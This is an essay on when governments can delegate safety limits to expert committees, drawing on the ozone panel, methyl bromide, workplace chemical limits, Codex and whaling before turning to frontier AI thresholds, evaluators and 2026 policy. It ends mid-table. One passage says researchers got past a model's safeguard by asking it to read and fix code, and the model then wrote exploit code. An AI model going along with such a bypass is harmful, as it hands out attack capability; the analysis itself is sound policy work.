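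The panel could not impose any of this, since the governments make the decisions. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide for new delegates and panel members, explains that the panel supplies technical information and does not recommend policy.

They can still decide quickly, because they don't need a new treaty to tighten the limit on a chemical already covered. Under the original rules, according to Gareau, a two-thirds majority could tighten a limit if those countries accounted for half of the world's CFC consumption. The new limit bound every member, including those that voted against it. In 1990 governments turned the 50 per cent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

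### Why companies sent their best people

Companies have no obvious reason to lend their best engineers to a regulator, because the engineers' time is valuable and they might help write rules that cost their employer money. According to Issues in Science and Technology, most attempts to recruit them therefore produce either advice too vague to use or a forceful defence of current practice.

The ozone panel did better mainly because governments had already agreed to the first cuts. Companies that used CFCs knew they would have to replace at least some of them, and wanted help. A working group brought together more expertise on each problem than even the largest company had. Its members were also protected from antitrust law, which might otherwise have made it risky for competitors to cooperate. They learned which markets were about to open up, and many enjoyed working with the best engineers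 from rival firms.

The organisers guarded against bias by choosing members who knew the same subject but had different financial interests. An engineer whose company sold one alternative to CFCs would face questions from an engineer whose company sold another. Both might want to rush the switch, but the firms that used CFCs would have to pay for it and so had reason to object.

This arrangement could fail in two ways. When companies thought they could block further limits, they did not send serious people, and the reports were weak. Members also stopped sharing what they knew when a technical judgement could determine whether a particular company's product succeeded or failed.

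Gareau puts more weight on profit. The experts helped to find a solution that suited the largest CFC producers well. These companies could afford to develop substitutes that their smaller competitors could not, and some substitutes earned up to ten times as much as CFCs. By 1989 the three smallest American producers had been sold. The most important early substitutes also damaged the ozone layer, though only 2 to 10 per cent as much as CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed only to a non-binding plan to phase them out by 2040.

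These explanations are compatible. The threat of regulation created a market for substitutes, and the largest companies expected to do well in it. Neither depends much on there being few producers.

The engineers were not always optimistic. The committee on halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, could not agree that a complete phase-out was possible and proposed a 60 per cent cut. Industrialised countries nevertheless ended halon production by 1993, before they ended CFC production. Only a small fraction of the halon people bought was ever used to put out a fire. By avoiding unnecessary releases and managing existing stocks better, these countries could stop making halon before chemical substitutes were fully available.

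### Inhalers and strawberries

A complete ban on CFCs would have caused problems for people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. The treaty therefore allows exemptions for "essential" uses. Under UNEP's guide, a use qualifies if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if there is no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. A government nominates a use by the end of January, the relevant technical committee assesses it, and the members normally decide at their meeting later that year.

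Methyl bromide has a different test. Farmers used this gas to sterilise soil before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and half of that went on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries.

Regulators struggled with methyl bromide, which thousands of farmers used, even though only a few companies made it, as with CFCs. Gareau names five, in the United States, France and Israel. Unlike the CFC producers, these companies had no substitute to sell, so they could only lose from a ban.

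These companies had experts on the methyl bromide committee from the start. Its 65 members fought over the first report in 1994, and manufacturers and many users attacked it when it came out. In 1995 a majority thought a 50 per cent cut was feasible by 2001, while some thought producers could eliminate all of it by then and others thought they could cut only a few per cent. The people running the process had once expected obstruction from CFC producers. They said they never experienced it after letting those producers in, but did meet it with methyl bromide.

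Governments still agreed in 1997 that industrialised countries would end most uses of methyl bromide by 2005. They allowed exemptions for "critical" uses, and these are easier to get than exemptions for "essential" uses. A government has to find that losing methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption", and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to the crop and the circumstances. A strawberry grower would have had little chance of showing that strawberries were critical for the functioning of society, but could plausibly show that a ban would disrupt the market for them.

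The committee reported in 2003 that there were viable alternatives for every use in strawberry and tomato production. The American government disagreed. It relied on economists at the University of California, Davis, who had funding from the California Strawberry Commission and estimated what growers would lose to competitors elsewhere. Studies that the committee supported had found that a phase-out would benefit society as a whole. Both findings could be correct, since some growers can lose money from a policy that is worthwhile overall. Because the exemption test was vague, governments argued over whose losses mattered, and experts could not settle that with better measurements.

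American officials also warned at the 2003 meeting that refusing their request could endanger support for the treaty at home. The members allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the year use was supposed to stop. In 2007 the United States still had exemptions for more than 5,000 tonnes, compared with 700 for the European Union. Its last exemption for strawberry fields covered 2016, so the phase-out worked, but about a decade late.

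In 2006, an American court made decisions by the treaty's members harder to enforce. An environmental group had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that its rule on methyl bromide broke conditions the members had set. The court refused to give those conditions the force of American law. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the judges saw serious constitutional questions in letting an international body make rules for Americans.

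Having few producers was not enough on its own. The comparison suggests industry expertise helps a committee when companies can profit from the change, or at least can't avoid it, and when other participants know enough to challenge them.

### Company influence on workplace limits

American limits on chemicals in workplace air show what can happen when companies contribute expertise without these checks. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private organisation, has published recommended limits since the 1940s. In 1971 the US government based legal limits for about 400 substances on the ACGIH's 1968 list, and many of those limits are still in force.

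Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem studied the committee's records in 1988 and found that unpublished information from companies had been important in setting limits for 104 substances, and was the only basis for 15 of them. They tried to get copies of this material but mostly failed. Employees of Dow and DuPont, officially listed as consultants, had been mainly responsible for limits on chemicals that their own employers made.

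Two years later, S. A. Roach and Stephen Rappaport checked the limits against the human studies the committee had cited. The committee defined its limits as levels at which nearly all workers could be exposed repeatedly without harm. Yet most of the studies of workers exposed at or below the limit found ill effects, and some found that every worker was affected. The limits correlated poorly with how often workers fell ill and strongly with the exposures companies had reported. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had often recorded what industry was already achieving. Officials did much the same when they based computer export limits on what manufacturers planned to sell.

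ACGIH maintains that its committee considers only health, not cost or feasibility, and that its limits aren't meant to become law. It also says that committee members serve as individuals, and it has adopted conflict-of-interest rules. Its point about the law is fair, because the government chose to turn advice into legal limits. Company data may also have been the only data available for some chemicals. But that doesn't explain why the limits followed existing exposures so closely, and nobody can check unpublished evidence.

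The ozone panel's current rules deal with several of these problems. According to UNEP, members may not take instructions from a government or company, and must declare their jobs, shares, patents and research funding every year. If a member keeps an interest secret for commercial reasons, the panel must exclude that person from all discussion of related topics. A three-quarters majority of the main panel can stop one of its members from working on a subject. Strong opinions don't count as a conflict of interest, since the panel wants people who disagree. But the meetings are closed to observers, so outsiders have to trust that members apply these rules properly.

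### Thresholds that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies write their own limits, which gives them more control than chemical companies had over either of these committees. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) examines the policies that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds: those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Eight of the twelve gave conditions for halting a model's development.

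Even when companies agree on the danger, they measure it against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. That is easier to deny once rivals have similar models, a problem OpenAI avoids by using a fixed date.

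Companies can also change their policies whenever they like. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to check that overall risk did not rise much. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

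Anthropic made the most important change. In METR's review, it was one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A company can reasonably argue that it shouldn't have to keep a promise to stop if its rivals don't, because stopping alone may leave the world with equally dangerous models from less careful developers. But every company in a close race can make this argument, and a close race is also when a company will be most tempted to cut corners, so a promise that lapses then does little to restrain anyone.

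Having few firms could help. Issues in Science and Technology points out that in a concentrated industry, the first company to adopt an expensive safety measure may lose business to the others, but that none loses much if they all adopt it together. An outside body could set one date and one threshold for all of them. The companies might welcome this if each believed the others would comply.

### How many companies could cross a line?

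Only a few companies can build the most capable models at any given time, but the number that can build a model with a given level of ability grows quickly. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models overall. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the best open-weight models can complete tasks about half as long as the best models overall can.

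The estimate describes general ability, and the gap could be wider or narrower for hacking or biology. Still, if a committee restricted a dangerous ability in January, a model that anyone can download for free might have it by the summer. Nobody can recall the files once people have downloaded them, and users can remove many of the safeguards. The committee would then have to influence millions of people instead of a handful of companies. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so American or European regulators could not simply order them to stop publishing.

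This limits how long a committee can count on having few firms to watch. Its best chance is to act when the first models reach a threshold, and to strengthen defences in the months before open-weight models catch up. A safety limit will last only if open-weight developers accept it too.

### Who knows enough to judge?

Much AI expertise has moved into companies. Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. The figures cover only the first jobs of graduates from North American universities, and most of those jobs were not at frontier AI companies. They show a trend, but a government can't use them to estimate how many people are left to hire.

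Computing power has also shifted towards companies. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the team had catalogued, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Their data covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Without a supercomputer, academics can test a finished model if a company gives them access, but they can't train their own to find out how a dangerous ability develops.

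The problem is worse for some limits than for others. To judge whether a model has found a serious flaw in a browser, a committee can ask the people who maintain the browser. University virologists and government laboratories know more than AI companies do about what it takes to make a virus. But few outsiders can tell whether a model is speeding up AI research, because most of the evidence is in the companies' own records and the people who can interpret it work there. The committee would depend most on company staff for this limit and would have the most trouble checking what they said.

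The makeup of the ozone panel would also be hard to copy. Companies that used CFCs knew a lot about them and wanted to stop using them before the limits tightened. Banks and software companies that use AI mostly want more capable models, and they rarely know how the developers trained them. Rival AI developers could challenge each other's claims, but a ruling that one company's model is too dangerous to release could be worth billions to its competitors. Stakes like these made members of the ozone working groups stop sharing information.

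AI companies would probably be more helpful on safeguards than on thresholds. They all need ways to prevent misuse of their models and contain agents, and none gains much when a rival suffers an embarrassing break-in. If governments had already fixed a date for stronger safeguards, company engineers would have a reason to pool what they know, as the engineers on the ozone panel did. They would have much less reason to be frank about whether their own models had crossed a threshold.

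### What experts think of self-set thresholds

People who work on AI policy are wary of letting companies set their own safety limits. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

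| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
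| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The panels in the fourth statement would include AI companies, along with governments, academics, campaign groups and people affected by the risks, so the respondents were not trying to exclude companies. They also scored the idea that AI companies should provide input at 1.12.

Schuett and colleagues report the largest differences between the private sector and everyone else on other questions. Private-sector respondents tended to oppose using training computation to choose models for closer scrutiny (−0.17, against 0.79 for the rest). They were also less keen on requiring a company to notify an independent public body when its model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50, against 1.33). This fits the worry about self-interest, though people in companies may also know more about how such rules would work in practice.

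The survey can't show what AI experts in general believe. The researchers invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's own network of AI policy experts, and 166 took part. Between 126 and 128 of them answered the questions about who should set thresholds. The comparison between sectors may rest on very few people. The private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are all multiples of one-twelfth, as one would expect if only 12 people had answered. The researchers also never asked whether thresholds were a good idea. The results are better evidence of which arrangements policy experts would trust than of which would work.

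### Independent evaluators and auditors

One way to provide the outside checks that the experts prefer is to have evaluators from an independent organisation work inside the company. They could read internal records, watch training as it happens and talk to staff, which would give them much of the access that METR says it needs to confirm a company's safety claims.

But they would be there only with the company's permission. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, yet it can't test unreleased models unless the companies agree, and OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators know that if they write a harsh report, they may lose access to the next model and the company can invite a friendlier evaluator. They may soften a sentence or drop a doubtful finding even if the company never threatens them or asks them to.

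The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a similar problem by stationing its own inspectors at each nuclear plant. The plant's owner can't choose or dismiss them, and the commission moves them to another site after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. An AI evaluator with a legal right of entry and a fixed term would be in a much stronger position than an invited one.

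A government can also test models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it doesn't need companies as customers. It has hired staff from leading AI companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government probably has to hire such people to understand frontier models. They may still own shares in a former employer or hope to return, so they should have to declare these interests and stay out of decisions the interests could affect. The institute also relies mostly on companies voluntarily giving it access to models before release, so it shares some of METR's problem.

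A third-party auditor has the clearest conflict of interest when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings just below the legal limit. The researchers arranged independent measurements and found that many of the true readings were above it.

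For about half of 473 factories, selected at random, the regulator then assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year it also paid them more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

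A government could copy most of this for AI. Companies would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign the auditors and give them a legal right to see the evidence. A safety case would be harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions, because its reviewers rely on judgement. The public body could publish how often a second team reached a different conclusion. If the teams often disagreed, the body would need better tests as well as more independent auditors.

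## Will governments adopt and enforce the experts' lines?

An independent auditor can show that a company has crossed a safety limit, but a government must first adopt the limit and then act on the finding. Good science doesn't guarantee that it will do either. For example, governments setting food standards have reached opposite decisions from the same scientific advice.

### How food standards gained legal force

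Two UN agencies run the Codex Alimentarius Commission, or Codex, in which governments agree on food standards. JECFA, the committee that revised the acceptable daily intake of benzoic acid, advises Codex on additives and animal drugs. It proposes limits for residues in food, and governments then decide by vote or consensus whether to adopt them.

Codex standards have always been voluntary, and before 1995 a country could ignore one with few consequences. In January 1995, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health took effect. It was meant to reduce the trade barriers that arise when each country has its own rules. Peel (2004) explains how it works in *Risk Regulation Under the WTO SPS Agreement*. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that the rule is lawful. A country can choose a stricter rule, but it needs a scientific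 justification based on a risk assessment. If there isn't enough evidence for a risk assessment, the country can adopt a provisional rule, as long as it looks for better evidence and reviews the rule within a reasonable time.

The WTO can't repeal a national law, but when a country loses a case and keeps its rule, the WTO can allow the winner to raise tariffs on the loser's exports. A country that ignores a voluntary standard could now face higher tariffs.

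*Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* (2008) argues that Codex standards strip national regulators of their discretion, and that the WTO's appeal judges have made it "virtually impossible" to set stricter standards. Countries do face legal pressure to comply, especially small ones that depend on exports. But the claim is too strong for large economies, since the European Union still bans hormone-treated beef decades after losing a WTO case over it.

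Courts in the United States and Europe also review safety rules, but Peel finds that they usually defer to the regulator when the evidence is uncertain. She thinks they can do this because their own societies give them some guide to which risks are acceptable. WTO judges have no such guide for countries with different values, so they rely on science, which can't determine how much risk is worth taking.

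### Hormones and ractopamine

Governments fought harder over Codex standards after the standards gained legal weight. In July 1995, six months after the trade rules changed, Codex members adopted standards for five growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. JECFA had found the hormones safe when farmers used them properly. The European Community had already banned them.

The United States and Canada won a WTO case against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef in 1998, because the EU had no risk assessment that supported it. The EU kept the ban anyway. In 1999 WTO arbitrators let the United States retaliate against $116.8 million of European exports a year, and it put 100 per cent duties on products such as Roquefort cheese. In 2009 the two sides agreed that the EU would import more hormone-free beef and the United States would gradually drop the tariffs.

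The EU kept the ban despite the penalty. The tariffs were small for an economy of its size, and the ban was popular with voters.

The vote on ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner, was even closer. JECFA had set an acceptable daily intake of 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, and it proposed a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram of meat. A person who weighs 60 kg would have to eat 6 kg of meat at the limit every day to reach the acceptable intake. The proposed limit for kidneys was 90 micrograms per kilogram, so the same person would reach it with about 670 grams of kidney a day.

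China objected that its people eat more offal than JECFA had assumed. JECFA reviewed Chinese data in 2010 and kept its limits. EFSA, the European food safety agency, considered the human evidence too limited to set a safe intake for everyone, because it came from an experiment on six healthy men, one of whom withdrew after his heart began to race. Many European governments also disliked giving animals drugs just to make them grow faster, whether or not the residues harmed people.

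In July 2012 Codex members adopted the ractopamine limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. The EU, China and Russia kept their bans. Taiwan, which wanted trade talks with the United States, changed its law later that month to allow residues in beef. Several large American pork companies eventually stopped using ractopamine so they could sell to China.

The standard passed by two votes, but the result did not persuade the 67 countries that had voted against it. More toxicology might have answered EFSA's complaint about the six men, but it would not have answered the objection to using growth drugs at all.

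### A procedure for whales that the members did not use

The International Whaling Commission, in which governments set catch limits under a 1946 treaty, had a better scientific basis for its decision and got even less agreement. In 1982 its members voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, but left open the possibility of new limits once scientists knew more. Earlier limits had failed partly because they depended on facts about whale populations that nobody could measure.

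The commission's scientific committee spent several years designing a procedure for setting catch limits that needs only records of past catches and estimates of how many whales are alive. The scientists tested it in 100-year simulations of whale populations, using wrong counts and incomplete catch records to see whether the whales survived. The procedure allows no hunting of a population that it estimates to be below 54 per cent of its original size. It sets a lower catch limit when the data are poor, which gives whalers a reason to pay for better surveys.

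The committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure in 1993, but the member governments declined to adopt it. Philip Hammond, the committee's chairman, resigned, asking in his letter what the committee was for if governments treated its unanimous advice with such contempt. The member governments endorsed the procedure a year later but would not use it until they had agreed on a system of inspectors and observers. Those talks reached an impasse in 2006.

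It was reasonable to want inspectors, because a careful catch limit is useless if whalers lie about their catch, and Soviet fleets had hidden about 180,000 kills in the decades after the Second World War. But many governments opposed commercial whaling altogether, so they had little interest in the committee's calculation of how many whales people could kill without endangering the population.

Under the treaty, a member that formally objects to a decision does not have to follow it. Norway, which had objected to the suspension of commercial whaling, resumed whaling in 1993 and based its own catch limits on the committee's procedure. Japan left the commission in 2019 and says it uses the procedure too. The experts' work therefore mainly guides the countries that rejected the suspension.

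An AI committee could have the same trouble. It might carefully estimate how much risk a new model adds while governments argue about whether companies should build such models at all.

### Replacing the experts

Governments can also change the advice by changing the advisers. The seven members of the US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee advise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on limits for common air pollutants. The agency can reject their advice but has to explain why.

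In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred scientists who held the agency's research grants from serving on its advisory committees, arguing that the grants compromised their independence. The rule excluded many university specialists but left people with industry funding eligible. By the end of 2018 Pruitt and his successor, Andrew Wheeler, had appointed all seven members of the clean-air committee. Wheeler also dismissed a separate panel of about 20 specialists on fine particles, the soot-like pollution that causes heart and lung disease.

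In April 2019, the new committee told the EPA that its members lacked the expertise to review the evidence on particles and asked the agency to reinstate the panel. Wheeler offered consultants instead. The dismissed specialists met anyway and concluded that the yearly limit should fall from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to between 8 and 10. Most members of the official committee recommended keeping the limit at 12, and the EPA did so in 2020.

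The next administration dismissed the committee in 2021 and appointed a new one. Most of the new members favoured a limit of 8 to 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. The administration after that removed those members in January 2025, and in November its lawyers asked a court to strike down the new limit. Researchers published more evidence over these years, but the recommended limit depended more on who won the elections than on the research.

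Dunlop suggests that governments have some reason to keep their advisers, because suitable replacements are scarce. Three administrations in a row still replaced theirs. Replacements are even scarcer in frontier AI, where so many of the experts work for the companies. A government that wanted lenient advice would therefore have little trouble justifying appointments from the industry.

Fixed, staggered terms would help, as would letting scientific academies nominate some members. A determined government could still ignore the committee, but it would have to do so in public.

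### What has made governments go along

Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, argue that governments hardly ever give international bodies real power. With some reservations, they adopt Bradley and Kelley's definition of delegation, which they note is wide enough to include letting the International Olympic Committee award medals. Even so, they find only two conspicuous examples of states handing over important decisions: the European Union, which grew out of unusual circumstances after the Second World War, and the UN Security Council, whose powers had barely changed in 60 years. With rare exceptions, the other delegations are tightly controlled or concern highly technical matters.

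Guzman and Landsidle were writing to reassure Americans who feared that foreign officials would soon govern them, but their finding is discouraging for anyone designing an international AI body. They also explain what states give up by keeping control. If every state has to agree, only changes that leave no state worse off can pass. A body with its own authority could choose whatever did the most good overall, even if one country lost by it. A limit on frontier models would burden the United States and China most, so it is the sort of change that a unanimity rule tends to block.

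Their argument is about the power to decide, and Codex has had a lot of influence without that power. But its influence came from the WTO's tariffs. Members of the ozone treaty likewise restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and they paid poorer countries to comply.

Threats of this kind stop working once the country making them has nothing left to withhold. In the mid-1980s Japan agreed to withdraw its objection to the suspension of whaling because the United States was threatening to cut Japanese fishing in American waters. By 1988 the United States had ended that fishing anyway, to make room for its own boats. Japan went on killing whales under the treaty's exemption for scientific research.

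Governments are also more willing to let experts set limits if they keep the right to reject them. Dunlop notes that politicians who ask for scientific advice always keep the final decision. The veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the restrictions on majority voting in the ozone treaty both protect governments in this way. This protection makes it easier to join, but it also lets the country whose cooperation matters most leave when a limit starts to harm its interests.

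Delegating safety limits to experts helps most when powerful states already want roughly what the experts propose. The countries that made nuclear equipment had little trouble agreeing on a trigger list, because none of them wanted more countries to have the bomb. They already believed the equipment was dangerous in the wrong hands, but they needed experts to describe it.

### What governments have been willing to discuss

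In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI and have them operational, with a way of enforcing them, by the end of 2026.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed red lines on AI in September 2026 (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). But later that month Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt at a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

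The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments there to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight. The summit's own request was weaker, and Guterres describes it in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* as a call for governments "to begin discussions". About a month before its deadline, the red-lines campaign looked almost certain to miss it.

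One proposal at Bridgetown did include a penalty for staying out. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a set of principles called the Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted access to markets to depend on agreeing to them. This resembles the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, and it could work if the EU adopted it, because few AI companies would want to give up European customers. For now it is one president's suggestion, and it covers principles rather than measurable limits.

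The United States and China have talked to each other more than either has engaged with the UN. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

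On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had fixed the next round of talks for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place, since neither government seems to have publicised one by early December.

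In the meantime, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This is the closest thing to an international red line that 2026 produced. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would check. The White House did put in writing the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

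The two countries also give up little under the understanding, since both armed forces have their own reasons to keep commanders in charge. Limits on commercial models would be a much harder test. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. So far the governments have agreed to compare testing methods, which commits neither to act on a bad result.

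Rivalry slows progress but does not rule it out. In the week of Bessent's remarks about Shenzhen, American officials moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips in other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow signed arms treaties even while the Wassenaar Arrangement's predecessor, a Western club, kept technology from the Soviet Union. Those treaties had detailed counting rules and ways to check compliance, which the AI talks do not yet have.

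### What companies have promised and the EU has enacted

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on what they call "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes four commitments. Each company will set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave. It will assign an internal team to make the controls work, hire an outside auditor to check the controls and the team, and have an independent board committee oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

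The four commitments are promises about how a company organises itself, and none states a level of danger at which the company must hold back a model. Nobody has decided what counts as "robust", and a company could satisfy a lenient auditor with thresholds it chose itself.

The accord may be more enforceable than it looks because, as the Cato Institute notes, the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. But Cato also notes that the accord leaves open what the penalties would be, whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution, and what happens to a new company that never signed. It worries that this vagueness gives the government too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes.

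The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that letting each company choose its own auditor is the weakest part of the accord. The think tank approves of this arrangement because it avoids government licensing, which can be slow.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls and will "aim" to have the board committees meet. This schedule is reasonably quick for six large companies and shows that the accord was more than symbolic. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported at the signing that the US government was considering giving the accord legal force. The milestones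 set in December are still voluntary, and several bills on frontier AI are pending in Congress.

The EU has gone much further in law. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

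The Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the Commission a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then investigate. The panel itself cannot restrict a model, so its authority is closer to that of Britain's Climate Change Committee than to that of a nuclear licensing board.

However, the EU has let companies draw many of the lines. The Act's compute threshold determines which developers have extra duties, not which models are too dangerous to sell. Under a code of practice published in 2025, developers are asked to define their own levels of unacceptable risk and explain them. The code is optional, and Meta refused to sign it. The Commission can challenge a company's choices, but it has no threshold set by experts to compare them with.

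It is also uncertain whether the Commission would order an American company to withdraw a leading model. Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. The hormone dispute shows that Europeans will put up with tariffs to defend a popular rule, but they could do without American beef fairly easily. A ban on a leading AI model would hurt European firms that had built products around it, and they would complain at once.

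### Stopping a release

In the clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model, the US government had no rule for doing so. In June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified security weaknesses and wrote code to exploit one of them.

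Days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls. TechCentral reports that Anthropic had to disable them worldwide overnight. The company disputed how serious the problem was and showed that rivals' less capable models could do the same thing. It restored access two weeks later, after negotiations that it said had followed no rules or protocol.

The episode shows that the US government can stop a release. It did so within days, against one of the leading companies, using a law meant for physical goods. Users in every other country lost the models too, and their governments had no say.

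The order is much weaker evidence that Washington would enforce limits drawn by experts. Lutnick had no published threshold to apply. If rival models could do the same thing, as Anthropic claimed, an even-handed threshold would have caught them too. Anthropic could not know in advance what would trigger the order or what would lift it. The order may still have been justified, since officials may have had intelligence they could not publish, and a two-week pause is a modest burden if the danger is real. Outsiders cannot tell, because nobody said beforehand what would count as too dangerous.

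The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any AI company that became inconvenient. TechCentral also quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, who warned instead that voluntary compliance turns a standard into a suggestion. He argued that international standards for banks and against money laundering worked because countries faced real penalties for ignoring them. Both warnings fit American policy, which in 2026 included severe penalties that weren't based on any standard, as well as promises with no clear penalty for breaking them.

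China's government can also stop a release. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The assessment concentrates on political and other forbidden content, so it is little evidence of whether the government would block a model that could help with hacking or biological weapons.

A published expert threshold would make orders like Lutnick's easier to predict and to challenge in court. A government that wanted companies and allies to trust its decisions should welcome that, because credibility is one of the main reasons to delegate. An administration that prefers to decide case by case would see the threshold as a loss of power. It might let experts advise it on which models are dangerous, but not let them decide when a model is safe enough to leave alone.

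## Must the conditions exist first, or can an expert body create them?

The usual conditions for delegating safety limits to experts are settled science, a measurable endpoint, few regulated firms and willing governments. A government that wants advice on AI limits but won't give up the final decision meets only some of them. It should wait if all four must exist before experts set limits, but waiting could be a mistake if a working committee can create some of them.

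The table shows the conditions when experts first drew each line and how the line did on the four tests of success. An asterisk marks a judgement that an informed person could dispute.

| Case | Settled science | Measurable endpoint | Few regulated | Willing governments | Adopted | Obeyed | Revised | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray workers, 1934 | Partly* | Yes | No | No* | Later | Mostly* | Yes | Probably* |
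| Workplace chemicals, 1940s | Partly* | Yes | No | No* | Later | Unclear* | Rarely in law | Some* |
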